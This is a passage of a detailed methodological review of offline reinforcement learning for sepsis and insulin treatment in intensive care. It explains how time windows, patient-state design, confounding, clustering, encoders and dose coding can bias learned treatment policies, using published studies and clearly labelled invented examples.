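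Databases usually date a blood test by when staff drew the sample, but doctors see the result later. A lactate sample taken at 11:50 belongs to the window that ends at 12:00, even if the result arrives at 12:40. A policy trained on such data would need a value that doctors do not yet have when they ask for a recommendation at noon. Researchers can avoid this by using the time the result became available, if the database records it.

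The shift also leaves the treatment in the first window without a preceding state, so it never becomes an action. If a record begins when a patient arrives in shock and the windows are four hours long, the algorithm cannot learn decisions about the first four hours of resuscitation. Records that begin well before the onset of sepsis lose less.

A larger problem is that the state is now out of date. If measurements and doses are spread evenly over their windows, the average dose comes one window length, Δt, after the average measurement. With four-hour windows, the state describes the patient about four hours before the treatment, and doctors usually react much faster than that.

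Suppose the patient in the first example had an average pressure of 70 from 4:00 to 8:00. Shifted pairing combines that 70 with the vasopressor given in the next window, when the average was 65. In the prepared data, the patient received a vasopressor at an acceptable pressure, and the pressure then fell. The fall looks like a result of the treatment, although the patient was treated because the pressure had fallen to 50.

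### When the cause looks like the effect

Frost and colleagues call this causal inversion. They describe shifted pairing as the recommended way to keep a treatment's effects out of the state, and they measured its cost in the 12,238 MIMIC-IV patients on insulin. They divided these patients' records into 19,449 episodes, starting a new one after any gap of more than 24 hours. They then looked for glucose readings that seemed to have prompted a change in insulin within four hours:

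| Glucose reading | Change in insulin | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10.0 mmol/L | rate increased | 39,342 |
| Below 3.9 mmol/L | rate reduced or infusion stopped | 2,049 |

They placed each pair in windows of one, two, three and four hours. The action was the time-weighted average insulin rate in the current window, and the state was the average glucose in the previous window. In over 70% of the pairs, the reading and the response fell in the same window, so the response came before the reading in the prepared data. The share was high even with one-hour windows and rose as the windows got wider.

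Suppose a patient's glucose is 8 in one window and rises to 14 early in the next, and a nurse increases the insulin a few minutes later. The data show a glucose of 8, then more insulin, then a higher glucose, so insulin seems to raise blood glucose when it actually lowers it. Similarly, if the nurse stops the insulin after a low reading, stopping it seems to have caused the low glucose. An algorithm trained on enough of these misordered transitions could learn to treat high glucose by giving less insulin. Later readings in the same window reduce the error, because they may already reflect the insulin's real effect.

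A simple calculation shows why the share is so high. If a response comes *d* minutes after a reading, and the reading is equally likely to fall anywhere in a window of width Δt, the chance that both fall in the same window is

1 − d/Δt

as long as *d* is less than Δt. For the median delay of 14 minutes after a high reading, this gives 77% with one-hour windows and 94% with four-hour windows. For the median delay of 8 minutes after a low reading, it gives 87% and 97%. The faster staff react, the more often the data reverse the order, so emergencies suffer most. To separate a reading reliably from a response 14 minutes later, the windows would have to be no wider than 14 minutes.

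The 70% is a share of the pairs, not of all transitions, and many windows contain no such pair. High readings make up 95% of the pairs, so the overall figure is weak evidence about low glucose, which can be more immediately dangerous. The thresholds also identify responses only indirectly. Some of the insulin increases may have been unrelated to the high reading before them, although the short median delays suggest that most were real responses.

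Frost and colleagues did not count such pairs for vasopressors. Staff adjust vasopressors while watching a continuous blood pressure monitor, so the delays are probably at least as short as for insulin, and shifted pairing probably reverses the order about as often. Fluids may be less affected when the decision to give them depends on a slower sign, such as urine output falling over several hours.

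Besides hiding abnormal readings in averages, the windows often merged two or more changes to the insulin rate into one action. If a nurse runs insulin at 6 units an hour for one hour and then stops it for three, the recorded action is 1.5 units an hour, a rate the nurse never chose. The algorithm may learn to recommend this rate because it appears in the data as an experienced nurse's decision.

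When a window merges several decisions, neither pairing can get the order right. A window might contain a high reading, an increase in insulin, a low reading and then the insulin being stopped. The low reading may result from the increase and is the reason for the stop, so it belongs between the two decisions. Same-window pairing puts both readings before both decisions, and shifted pairing puts them after.

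When a window contains a single decision, the better pairing depends on how fast doctors react and how fast the treatment works. Same-window pairing includes the reading that prompted the treatment but also some of the treatment's effect, while shifted pairing excludes both. For a drug that takes many hours to work, same-window pairing with one-hour windows should cause little bias, because almost none of the effect falls within the window. With vasopressors and four-hour windows, the reading, the decision and the effect can all occur within half an hour, so both pairings are often wrong.

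The insulin results do not justify going back to same-window pairing. In a simulated trial in the same study, policies learned from shifted four-hour windows did worse than the treatment in their training data, but Frost and colleagues did not test same-window pairing. In a simulation by Tang and colleagues, shifted pairing did better than same-window pairing. Together, the two studies suggest that keeping the original times is best, followed by shifted pairing and then same-window pairing, although they studied different illnesses in different simulators.

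### Ending the window when treatment starts

Researchers can also end a window when a treatment occurs. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues did this for 7,956 MIMIC-III patients with sepsis. They began with one-hour windows. If a treatment occurred partway through a window, they ended the window there and moved its later measurements to the next window. In their illustration, a treatment occurs 2.75 hours into the record, and the state for that decision uses measurements from 1.75 to 2.75 hours. They describe the method as rare in reinforcement learning but necessary to avoid adjusting for post-treatment variables.

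Applied to the invented patient, with four-hour windows, the method ends the second window at 10:00. The three ways of pairing then give these transitions:

| Method | From the first window | From the second window |
|---|---|---|
| Same-window pairing | 70, no drug → 65 | 65, drug → 80 |
| Shifted pairing | 70, drug → 65 | 65, drug → 80 |
| Window ends at treatment | 70, no drug → 50 | 50, drug → 80 |

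Only the last row shows that the pressure fell to 50 without the drug and rose to 80 with it. With the same method, each insulin response that Frost and colleagues counted would come after the reading that prompted it, however short the delay.

Separating measurements taken before a treatment from those taken after it requires accurate treatment times. Lu and colleagues used only admissions from 2008 to 2012, when the hospital's newer record system stored treatments in more detail. Even detailed records can be a few minutes off. If a nurse starts a vasopressor at 10:00 but enters it as 10:10, the state meant to describe the patient before treatment can include ten minutes of rising blood pressure caused by the drug.

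The windows also no longer have equal lengths, so the method fits better with a semi-Markov model like the one Fatemi and colleagues used for warfarin. When treatments follow each other closely, the window between them may contain no new measurements. If a doctor gives fluid at 10:00 and starts a vasopressor at 10:05, for example, the state for that five-minute window could consist mostly of values carried forward from before the fluid.

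Treated and untreated patients also no longer have comparable states. Suppose two patients' blood pressures both fall from 70 to 50 halfway through an hour. One gets a vasopressor a few minutes later, so the window ends there, and the latest reading in the state is 50. The other recovers without treatment, so the window runs to the end of the hour, and the latest reading is 70. The two patients were in the same condition when their doctors had to decide whether to treat them, but the algorithm never compares them. Few untreated patients have a latest reading of 50, and most of those who do failed to recover, which could make the drug look better than it is.

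Researchers could reduce this imbalance by giving each untreated window an artificial decision time, drawn at random from the times when doctors treated similar patients. Measurements after that time would move to the next window, as they do for treated patients. Frost and Harris avoided part of the problem by placing a decision point at every glucose measurement, whether or not staff then changed the dose.

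Measuring patients' state before treatment did not by itself produce sensible policies. Lu and colleagues used windows that ended at treatment throughout, and their main policy still recommended vasopressors at 60% of time points, compared with 16% for doctors. Among patients with SOFA scores below 5, it was five to seven times as likely as doctors to recommend them. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model did not account properly for how ill the patients were.

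They did not train a policy with ordinary windows for comparison, so their study cannot show how much difference the method made. Such a comparison would need many training runs. When Lu and colleagues changed only the network's random starting values, the share of time points at which the policy recommended no vasopressor ranged from 27% to 48%. With one run per method, a difference of 20 percentage points could be due to chance.

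## What the patient state contains and how patients are grouped

How well a model accounts for the severity of patients' illness depends on what the state contains. Lu and colleagues give two requirements. The state must include everything in the patient's past that affects what happens next, or the Markov assumption fails. It must also include whatever influenced the doctors' choice of treatment and also affects the outcome, or the estimates will be confounded.

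An invented example shows what goes wrong without the first property. Of 1,000 patients who enter a state for normal blood pressure, 900 were never in shock, and 2% of them die. The other 100 have just come out of shock, and 40% of them die. The model assigns all 1,000 the average risk, 5.8%. Any treatment that brings a patient in shock to a normal blood pressure, even a vasopressor dose high enough to cause harm later, then seems to cut the risk of death to 5.8%. This error would remain even if doctors had chosen every treatment at random.

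The second property matters because doctors don't toss coins. In the next example, also invented, one state merges mildly and severely ill patients, and doctors treat mostly the severe ones:

| Patients | Deaths without treatment | Deaths with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Severe | 12 of 20 (60%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Merged state | 20 of 100 (20%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |

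Treatment helps both groups, but the algorithm has only the last row, where treated patients die more often. It therefore withholds treatment and predicts that mortality will fall from the recorded 26.5% to 20%. Without treatment, 10% of the mild patients and 60% of the severe ones would die, so mortality would instead rise to 35%. Treating everyone would lower it to 22.5%.

*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains the general mechanism: selecting the patients who received a certain treatment also changes the mix of hidden characteristics among them. With *g* for the severity group, the merged state gives

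P(death | s, a) = Σ P(g | s, a) × P(death | s, a, g)

whereas the effect of giving everyone treatment *a* is

Σ P(g | s) × P(death | s, a, g)

The two formulas differ only in the weights. Severe cases make up 80% of the treated patients and 20% of the untreated ones, but half of all patients in the state. If the state included severity, the difference would disappear.

Lu and colleagues also want the state to include effect modifiers, which are variables that change how well a treatment works. Here the treatment saves 5 in 100 mild patients and 20 in 100 severe ones. If it also had a side effect that killed 10 in 100 patients in each group, the best policy would treat only the severe patients, which is possible only if the state distinguishes the two groups.

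### The bias against treatment in MIMIC-III

Liu and colleagues describe this bias in sepsis data, using 335,703 transitions from 21,189 MIMIC-III stays. They argue that mixed states push a policy towards less fluid and lower vasopressor doses, because healthier patients do well on little treatment.

Their remedy changes how the pipeline measures similarity between patients. Ordinary k-means gives every variable the same weight once they are on a common scale. If two random patients are compared on 47 independent variables, a large lactate difference of two standard deviations adds 4 to the squared distance between them, while the other 46 variables together add about 92. Two patients can therefore share a cluster despite differing in the one measurement that made a doctor start treatment.

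Liu and colleagues first apply canonical correlation analysis, which takes two sets of variables and finds the weighted sum of the first set that correlates most strongly with a weighted sum of the second, then the next such pair, and so on. The first set contains the patient's measurements and the last 12 hours of treatment. The second contains the doctor's next treatment, whether the patient died, and a label for no sepsis, sepsis or septic shock. Variables related to neither treatment nor outcome get little weight. Liu and colleagues then use k-means to group patients into 200 states based on the top five sums.

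To test the method, they looked at the 15 states with the most septic shock. With ordinary clustering, patients in shock received much higher median vasopressor doses than other patients in the same state, so doctors were acting on information that the state had lost. After the reweighting, the two groups' medians were much closer.

This is good evidence that the states became more uniform. However, the definition of septic shock includes having received vasopressors and enough fluid, so separating patients in shock from the rest partly separates treated patients from untreated ones. The comparison also covers only the states, not the policies learned from them, so it doesn't show how much of the bias the method removes.

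The improved model probably still groups some mild and severe cases in the same state. In that model, the value of a policy of giving no vasopressors and at most 100 mL of fluid per window does not differ significantly from the value of the clinicians' policy. This is hard to believe for a cohort that includes septic shock, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some mixing remains. Under the model, 69.9% of the doctors' recorded choices are also worse than the recommended treatment, with 99% confidence. But that confidence comes from relearning the values on random resamples of the same patients, and if a state mixes mild and severe cases, nearly every resample will mix them too.

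Raghu (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, got a similar result with a different method. Under weighted importance sampling, a policy of never giving either drug scored 10.7 and clinicians scored 9.8, although the uncertainty was larger than the difference. Raghu points out that doctors often give neither drug to patients who are recovering but rarely withhold both from patients who are dying. The recorded stays that match the no-drug policy are therefore mostly survivors' stays.

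### Changing one choice at a time

Lu and colleagues tested how much a learned policy depends on such choices. They started from a baseline model of their 7,956 patients and changed one part at a time. The baseline used one-hour windows and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to summarize up to 72 hours of measurements. The state also included the total dose of each treatment so far. The reward for each step was the fall in the patient's predicted log-odds of dying within 30 days. A deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action, learned the policy.

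They trained most versions five times and kept the run with the highest estimated value. The table shows how often each policy recommended no treatment or the highest of the five dose levels for patients in the test set. The GRU is another common type of recurrent network.

| Policy | No vasopressor | Highest vasopressor level | No fluid | Highest fluid level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, 1-hour windows | 84% | 4% | 60% | 10% |
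| Baseline (LSTM, 1 hour) | 40% | 16% | 68% | 13% |
| LSTM without treatment history | 0% | 13% | 0% | 38% |
| GRU, 1 hour | 23% | 17% | 61% | 8% |
| GRU without treatment history | 1% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Doctors, 4-hour windows | 74% | 7% | 51% | 13% |
| LSTM, 4 hours | 29% | 14% | 32% | 32% |
| GRU, 4 hours | 17% | 12% | 74% | 10% |

The table has narrow confidence intervals in the original (39 to 41% for the baseline's 40%), but these cover only the choice of test patients. Retraining the baseline with different random starting values moved the results much more. The share of time points without vasopressors had a standard deviation of 7.8 percentage points between runs, and the share without fluid 5.4. If other versions vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 11 points for vasopressors and 7.6 for fluid. Measured against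 that, the changes look like this:

| Change to the baseline | No vasopressor | No fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment history removed | −40 points (3.6 SD) | −68 points (8.9 SD) |
| GRU instead of LSTM | −17 points (1.6 SD) | −7 points (1.0 SD) |
| 4-hour windows | −11 points (1.0 SD) | −36 points (4.7 SD) |

This is a rough yardstick, since each published policy is the best of five runs and not a random one, but it separates the results well enough. The effect of removing treatment history is far larger than the noise and has the same direction with both encoders. The effect of switching from LSTM to GRU, which Lu and colleagues describe as a sign of high sensitivity, could be mostly chance.

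The windows need more care. Lu and colleagues conclude that four-hour windows make policies more aggressive, but the doctors' own share of windows with a vasopressor also rises, from 16% to 26%, because one dose is enough to make a longer window count as treated. The baseline policy recommended the drug 44 points more often than doctors gave it with one-hour windows and 45 points more often with four-hour windows, so for vasopressors there is no real change. For fluid there is one, but its direction depends on the encoder. With four-hour windows, the LSTM policy went from giving fluid less often than doctors to giving it more often. The GRU policy went from about as often to much less often. (The article's text describes the GRU change as an increase in fluid use, but its table shows a fall from 39% to 26% of time points.)

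The effect of changing the reward is the hardest to judge. Lu and colleagues replaced the hourly reward with a long-term one that combines survival time, up to a year, with the SOFA score at the end of the stay, using a constant, C, to set the balance between them. Every version recommended high fluid doses more often than the baseline. With C at 100, the policy gave the highest fluid level 40% of the time, compared with 6 to 14% for the baseline across random starts. However, the runs with long-term rewards varied more, and Lu and colleagues trained them for 15,000 steps instead of 100,000 and chose among them by a different criterion.

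The formula for the long-term reward also looks wrong. With C set to 100, the printed formula gives a reward of 0.41 to a patient who dies after six months, but at most 0.22 to a patient who survives the year. This may be a misprint, but if the code used the same formula, the result is weak evidence about long-term rewards in general.

### Why treatment history belongs in the state

The policies learned without treatment history in the patient state recommended a vasopressor at practically every time point, which Lu and colleagues call obviously harmful. They attribute this to past treatment affecting both later treatment and survival. A patient who has already received six litres of fluid is less likely to benefit from more, less likely to get more, and more likely to die. If the state omits those six litres, the patients who get no further fluid include many who are dying despite earlier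 treatment, or partly because of it, so giving more fluid looks like the better choice.

This is the same kind of confounding as in the merged state, but it biases the estimated effect of treatment in the opposite direction. Doctors treat severely ill patients more, so leaving severity out of the state makes treatment look harmful. Leaving out past treatment makes further treatment look beneficial, because doctors give less to patients who have already had a lot. A state that omits both could make treatment look better or worse than it is, and rare treatments can separately push a policy towards high doses. The baseline, which did include past treatment, overtreated mild cases and rarely gave the sickest patients the high doses that doctors commonly used.

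Including past treatment in the state also helps to satisfy the Markov assumption, because it distinguishes patients whose blood pressure is normal only because of a vasopressor. Lu and colleagues found that all three earlier deep Q-network studies of sepsis had left treatment history out. The mistake would not have been apparent from those studies' own scores. The GRU policy without history had an average estimated value of 9.8, compared with 2.9 for the baseline, even though it recommended the highest dose of both treatments most of the time.

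Liang and colleagues give a mathematical argument for including past actions in the patient state. Their model updates a hidden state *z* at each step. If the update does not include the action, changing an action has no effect on later steps of the calculation, because the recorded measurements are fixed. The gradient of future rewards with respect to the action is then zero. Since the only reward comes at the end, the algorithm would get no signal about any earlier treatment.

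The theorem holds for methods that learn by tracing an action's effect through such a model. It concludes that learning the long-term effects of early treatment becomes impossible. This seems too strong for Q-learning, which uses the next state recorded after each action. Liang and colleagues learn their policy with a method of this kind. For such methods, confounding is the better reason to include past treatment.

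### How stable k-means states are

Adding clusters makes the patients in each state more alike but leaves fewer examples of each treatment per state. The AI Clinician's median state has 226 visits, or about 9 for each of the 25 actions if doctors used them equally, which they don't. Liu and colleagues use 200 states and 30 actions, which leaves an average of 56 transitions per state-action pair.

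K-means also starts from random centres, and different starts give different clusters. Gottesman and colleagues grouped MIMIC-III sepsis patients into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated the procedure four times with new starting centres. On average, the new policies recommended the same treatment as the first one in only 26% of cases. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. Two policies that chose uniformly at random among 25 actions would agree 4% of the time.

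Small shifts in the borders between clusters can apparently change which treatment has the highest estimated value. These estimates are often based on only a few patients, so moving two or three patients who died into a neighbouring cluster may be enough to change the result. Choosing the best of 500 candidate models, as the AI Clinician's developers did, does not make the recommendations for individual states more stable.

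A cluster can also look medically sensible and still fail as a state. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes how the AI Clinician's developers examined the distribution of diagnosis codes across their clusters to check whether the states reflected patients' diagnoses and medical history. This check is useful, but unlike Liu and colleagues' comparison of vasopressor doses, it does not test whether doctors treated patients in the same cluster alike.

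### Encoders that summarize the history

The main alternative to clusters is an encoder, a neural network that turns a patient's record into a short list of numbers. Researchers usually train it to predict the next set of measurements from that list and the treatment given, then use the list as the state. A recurrent encoder updates the list at every step, so earlier measurements and treatments can still affect it.

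Raghu compared several ways of using the patient's history. A deep Q-network scored 9.8 with current measurements only, 10.4 when the state also included the previous three windows, and 11.0 with a recurrent encoder. The best score, 11.35, came from a table of 1,000 k-means clusters built on the current and previous three windows. Raghu concludes that past information helps, which is plausible, but the standard deviations of the four scores range from about 1.6 to 2.3. The no-drug policy scored 10.7, higher than all but two of the fifteen learned policies.

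The most systematic early comparison is *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Killian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). Using data from 19,418 MIMIC-III patients, they trained six recurrent encoders and one plain autoencoder that uses only the current measurements and the previous treatment. They then learned a policy from each encoder's representation with the same algorithm, batch-constrained Q-learning.

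Including patient history improved the predictions only slightly. The lowest mean squared error for a recurrent encoder was 0.465, compared with 0.480 for the plain autoencoder. Adding age, sex and other background information generally helped, but using more than 64 numbers to represent the patient state did not.

The differences between the policies were larger, but their ranking did not match the encoders' ranking by prediction accuracy. The encoder with the lowest error led to a worse policy than the plain autoencoder. The best policy by far came from a neural controlled differential equation (neural CDE), whose prediction error of 0.489 was slightly higher than the plain autoencoder's. Two simpler recurrent encoders also led to better policies than the plain autoencoder, and three led to worse ones.

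An encoder can predict a patient's next measurements well by predicting little change in most of them, and still lose the detail that made a doctor start a drug. Killian and colleagues found that, without extra training, the encoders' states did not correlate with standard severity scores. Training the encoders to produce this correlation made the states separate survivors from non-survivors better, but did not improve the predictions or the policies.

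Another possible reason for the neural CDE's success is that its state contains information from the future. The method fits a smooth curve, a cubic spline, through a patient's measurements and updates the state along the curve. The curve's shape at 12:00 depends partly on readings taken after 12:00, so the state at 12:00 reflects those later readings unless the curve is refitted at every step from earlier readings alone. Killian and colleagues rejected a related method because of this kind of leak. The neural CDE's prediction error was ordinary, which suggests that any leak was small, but this is worth checking before anyone adopts the method.

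Newer results have made the ranking less certain. Gao (2025), in *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural CDE on the same kind of cohort and found that the policy's score depended on when the encoder's training stopped. Under weighted importance sampling, with survival counted as +1 and death as −1, the policy scored 0.92 with an encoder saved at a good point in training and 0.0000003 with one trained for too long. Gao also found that severity scores help once training is stable, and attributes Killian and colleagues' opposite finding to unstable training.

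A score that close to zero probably means that the policy agreed with almost none of the recorded trajectories and the weights vanished, not that half the patients would die. The 0.92 is also doubtful. Gao chose the settings from 18,432 combinations using this same score and reports the result on the validation patients, so some of the advantage could be luck.

Khakharova, Sakizloglou and Lambers (2025), in *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, tried encoders that represent a stay as a graph, with each window linked to the next by the treatment given between them. Both graph encoders had the full history, but one led to a policy that scored 0.75 and the other to a policy that scored just above 0.5. The plain autoencoder's policy scored 0.68. Again, the worst policy came from the encoder with the best predictions, in this case the second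 graph encoder.

The studies rank encoders by scores that do not clearly exceed what doctors achieved. In Khakharova and colleagues' cohort, about 6% of patients died, so the doctors' average on the same scale is about 0.88, or somewhat less if the score discounts later outcomes. Killian and colleagues' best policy scored about 0.78 in a cohort where the recorded average is about 0.82.

Recent studies build the patient state in different ways. Sun and Tang use one of the simpler recurrent encoders from Killian and colleagues' comparison, trained to reconstruct the current measurements and predict the next ones. *ClinSDT* (2026) uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and limits its input to information available before each treatment decision. Liang and colleagues add clinical notes. In their fitted Q-evaluation on MIMIC-III, a version of the AI Clinician scored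 0.487, below the clinicians. Their own method improved more with nursing notes (scoring 0.624) than with radiology and microbiology reports (0.596).

*Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) reduces 41 variables to the SOFA score and 10 principal components, the weighted sums that preserve the most variation between patients. Much like ordinary k-means, this method can give a lot of weight to variables that vary widely but don't influence doctors, and little weight to rare but alarming signs.

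The two requirements for a state support using a recurrent encoder that includes past treatment more strongly than any of these scores do. Such an encoder can still fail if its training rewards the wrong details. A direct test would check whether doctors' doses still depend on recorded measurements once the state is known. If they do, the encoder has discarded something that doctors used.

### What no encoder can recover

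An encoder computes the state from the recorded history, so two patients with identical records always get the same state. If one of them has an illness missing from the data, such as the lung tumour in one of the stays that Ji and colleagues inspected, changing the network will not give them different states.

*Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) shows the effect of leaving a diagnosis out of the patient state, using a sepsis simulator where the true answer is known. Simulated patients have four vital signs, and diabetes affects how they respond to treatment. The recorded policy took diabetes into account, but the learning algorithm did not have that information. The resulting estimates were inaccurate, with much larger errors for diabetic patients. The combined model closely resembled the non-diabetic patients, so an average over all patients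 would have understated the problem.

The record sometimes contains indirect evidence of what it leaves out. A diabetic patient's glucose may swing more widely over a day, and a recurrent encoder can use that pattern. Earlier treatment can also reflect what previous doctors noticed. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) applies a more formal version of this idea, proximal learning, which uses recorded variables as stand-ins for a hidden one. In its simulated clinic, patients who look equally ill differ in an unrecorded risk that affects how well they respond to aggressive treatment. The ordinary transition model misrepresented how patients' conditions developed. The corrected model was consistently closer to the truth from the second step onwards, although the hidden risk never appeared in its data. However, the method needs suitable stand-ins, and a doctor's impression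 that a patient looks grey may leave no trace in the record until after treatment has begun.

Records make it hard to tell how much of this information is missing. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained 81 models on hourly data from 33,779 patients to predict changes in three severity scores 6 to 18 hours ahead. Including the actual fluid and vasopressor doses barely improved the predictions, and swapping in other patients' doses barely worsened them. Yet models predicted the doses themselves poorly from the state, especially for fluid, so patients with similar records did receive different treatment.

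They suggest that unrecorded differences between patients, or chance, may explain more of the variation in outcomes than the doses do. Doses may vary because of doctors' habits, which provides the comparisons that reinforcement learning needs, or because doctors noticed something that nobody recorded, which confounds those comparisons. Both would look the same in the data, so Gottesman and colleagues recommend asking experienced clinicians whether the state leaves out anything they would want to know before choosing a dose.

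## How doses are coded and rare treatments filtered

A doctor can set a vasopressor dose anywhere on a continuous scale, but a model that counts transitions needs a short list of treatments. The AI Clinician therefore uses five levels per drug (zero and four quartiles). In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) adjusted fluids for their salt concentration and converted vasopressors to equivalent doses of noradrenaline before sorting doses into these levels. To turn a recommended action back into a dose, they took the median of the doses in that level.

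The model treats the 25 actions as unrelated. Patients who received 0.07 µg/kg/min contribute nothing to its estimate for 0.09, because the two doses fall on either side of the 0.08 cut-off. Doses of 0.5 and 2 µg/kg/min, however, count as the same treatment.

### Quartiles and clinical thresholds

Quartiles are convenient because each level contains about the same number of windows, but the cut-offs depend on the cohort. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) applied the same procedure to hourly MIMIC data and got vasopressor cut-offs of 0.061, 0.15 and 0.313 µg/kg/min, compared with the AI Clinician's 0.08, 0.22 and 0.45. A dose of 0.4 µg/kg/min is therefore in the highest level in the 2023 study and the second highest in the AI Clinician.

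Quartiles divide fluid doses most finely at low volumes, where the differences matter least. The AI Clinician's cut-offs are 50, 180 and 530 mL in four hours, so 30 mL and 100 mL fall in different levels, while 600 mL and 3 litres fall in the same one. Ji and colleagues found that doctors most often gave 30 mL in one patient state, and interpret this as a slow drip to keep the intravenous line open. It hardly matters whether such a drip delivers 30 or 100 mL. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) moved the cut-offs to 500 mL, 1 litre and 2 litres in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, on the advice of a critical care physician.

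| Fluid in 4 hours | Level with quartiles | Level with clinical thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mL | 2 | 2 |
| 100 mL | 3 | 2 |
| 400 mL | 4 | 2 |
| 600 mL | 5 | 3 |
| 1.5 litres | 5 | 4 |
| 3 litres | 5 | 5 |

The clinical levels are easier to defend medically but leave less data for large volumes. In the AI Clinician's data, 58% of windows contain some fluid but no more than 530 mL, and nearly all would fall into a single clinical level. The 19% above 530 mL would be spread over three levels. Sun and Tang use the clinical levels, but quantiles remain common. Liu and colleagues use quintiles, with the highest fluid level starting at 960 mL, and *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) sets all its levels by quantiles.

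### Brief doses that count as long ones

The vasopressor level depends only on the highest dose in the four-hour window. A patient who gets 0.5 µg/kg/min for the first 20 minutes and nothing afterward is coded at the highest level, the same as a patient who gets 0.5 throughout and receives 12 times as much of the drug. The first patient's average dose is 0.04 µg/kg/min, which belongs in the lowest non-zero level.

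This makes high doses look safer, because patients who need a vasopressor only briefly tend to be less ill. In an invented example, 100 four-hour windows are coded at the highest dose level. The drug ran only briefly in 30 of them, where 3 patients die, and throughout the other 70, where 28 die. The model estimates a death rate of 31% for the highest level, but the rate is 40% among patients who received the drug for the full four hours, which is how a doctor following the recommendation would give it. The same rule may also contribute to the model's prediction that patients leave intensive care while on vasopressors.

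Wider windows increase the distortion because 20 minutes of treatment count as one hour in a one-hour window and as eight hours in an eight-hour window.

Two other intensive-care studies use the amount given instead of the peak. *POPCORN* (2020) adds up the vasopressor given in each hour, and *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (2020) divides the total by the time between decisions. Both methods would correct the example above, but they cannot distinguish a short infusion at 0.5 from a steady one at 0.04. Researchers could keep the average as the action and include in the next state the dose still running at the end of the window. The state would then show which patients had come off the drug, and the number of possible actions would stay the same.

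### The filter on rare actions

Doctors gave vasopressors in about 17% of the AI Clinician's windows, but 20 of the 25 actions include one. If those windows were spread evenly across states and actions, each of the 20 actions would occur about twice in a state with the median 226 visits. Vasopressor use is concentrated in the more severe states, but many combinations of state and action still have very few examples.

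The pipeline therefore drops actions that doctors took fewer than five times in a state. Accounts differ on whether exactly five is enough. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues present this as a safety measure, because it limits the policy to treatments that doctors chose relatively often. But the filter counts four-hour windows rather than patients, so one patient who stays in the same state on the same treatment for 20 hours supplies five windows, which is either enough to pass or one short.

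Ji and colleagues report in a footnote that the policy defaults to no treatment if no action in a state passes the filter. This default is strange because "no treatment" must also have failed the filter. If a state has 60 visits spread evenly over 20 actions, each action has only three examples, so the filter drops them all. The policy then recommends giving nothing to patients whom doctors almost always treated. Tang and colleagues instead default to the most frequent action, which at least reflects what doctors did.

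In their 2019 reply to critics, Komorowski and colleagues defended the filter by counting how often doctors had taken the recommended action. Doctors had done so more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, almost a third, the recommendation matched at most 5% of doctors' decisions, which is 11 windows in a state of median size.

### Six survivors out of six

Ji and colleagues examined one such state in their rebuilt model, the one in which doctors most often gave 30 mL of fluid. It occurs 632 times in the training data, and its typical measurements are mostly normal apart from a slightly raised white blood cell count. Doctors gave 30 mL and no vasopressor 161 times, and 148 of those patients survived. The learned policy instead recommends 848 mL and a vasopressor at 0.13 µg/kg/min. Only 6 patients had received that treatment, and all of them survived.

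The estimated survival rates are 100% and 92%, and the algorithm takes the higher one without considering how many patients are behind it. But six survivors are weak evidence. If the true survival rate with the rare treatment were 85%, worse than with usual care, the chance of seeing six survivors out of six would be

0.85⁶ = 0.38

or 38%. With a true rate of 70%, it would still be 12%. A standard 95% confidence interval for six out of six runs from 54% to 100%.

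The algorithm also compares many treatments at once, which makes it much more likely that one will look best by chance. Suppose a state has five rare treatments, each given to six patients and each with a true survival rate of 85%. The chance that none of the five has a record of all six patients surviving is (1 − 0.38)⁵, or about 9%. In the other 91% of cases, at least one treatment appears better than usual care, although all five are worse. The table gives the same calculation for larger groups.

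| Patients per rare treatment | Survivors needed to beat 148 of 161 | Chance for one treatment | Chance for at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 38% | 91% |
| 21 | 20 | 16% | 57% |
| 100 | 92 | 3% | 13% |

Narrow fluid levels add to the problem because they can split what is practically one treatment into three actions. The algorithm then gets three noisy estimates of the same effect and can choose the highest.

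Survival counts keep the arithmetic simple, but policy iteration scores an action by the values of the states its patients moved to next. With six patients, the score therefore depends on where they happened to move over four hours. The value of each next state is also the highest of several noisy estimates, so it tends to be too high, and these errors accumulate over successive steps. If taking the maximum adds one point of error at each step, the total over 13 steps is about 12 points on the scale from −100 to +100.

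### A preference for vasopressors

To see whether this state was typical, Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states where doctors had least often chosen the recommended action. Doctors had taken that action an average of 6.4 times per state, barely enough to pass the filter, and their most common action 154.5 times. In 99 of the 100 states, the most common action included no vasopressor. The policy recommended one in 87 of them, and in 49 the dose was large (in the upper half of non-zero doses). These 100 states account for 26.2% of all transitions in the training data.

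The figures are close to what random choice would produce. Where usual care includes no vasopressor, 20 of the 24 other actions include one, and 10 include a large dose. Picking among the 24 at random would therefore give a vasopressor in 83% of these states and a large dose in 42%. The comparison is rough because the filter removes some of the 24, but it shows that a preference for vasopressors can arise without any evidence that they help, because any rarely used treatment is likely to include a vasopressor when doctors usually give none.

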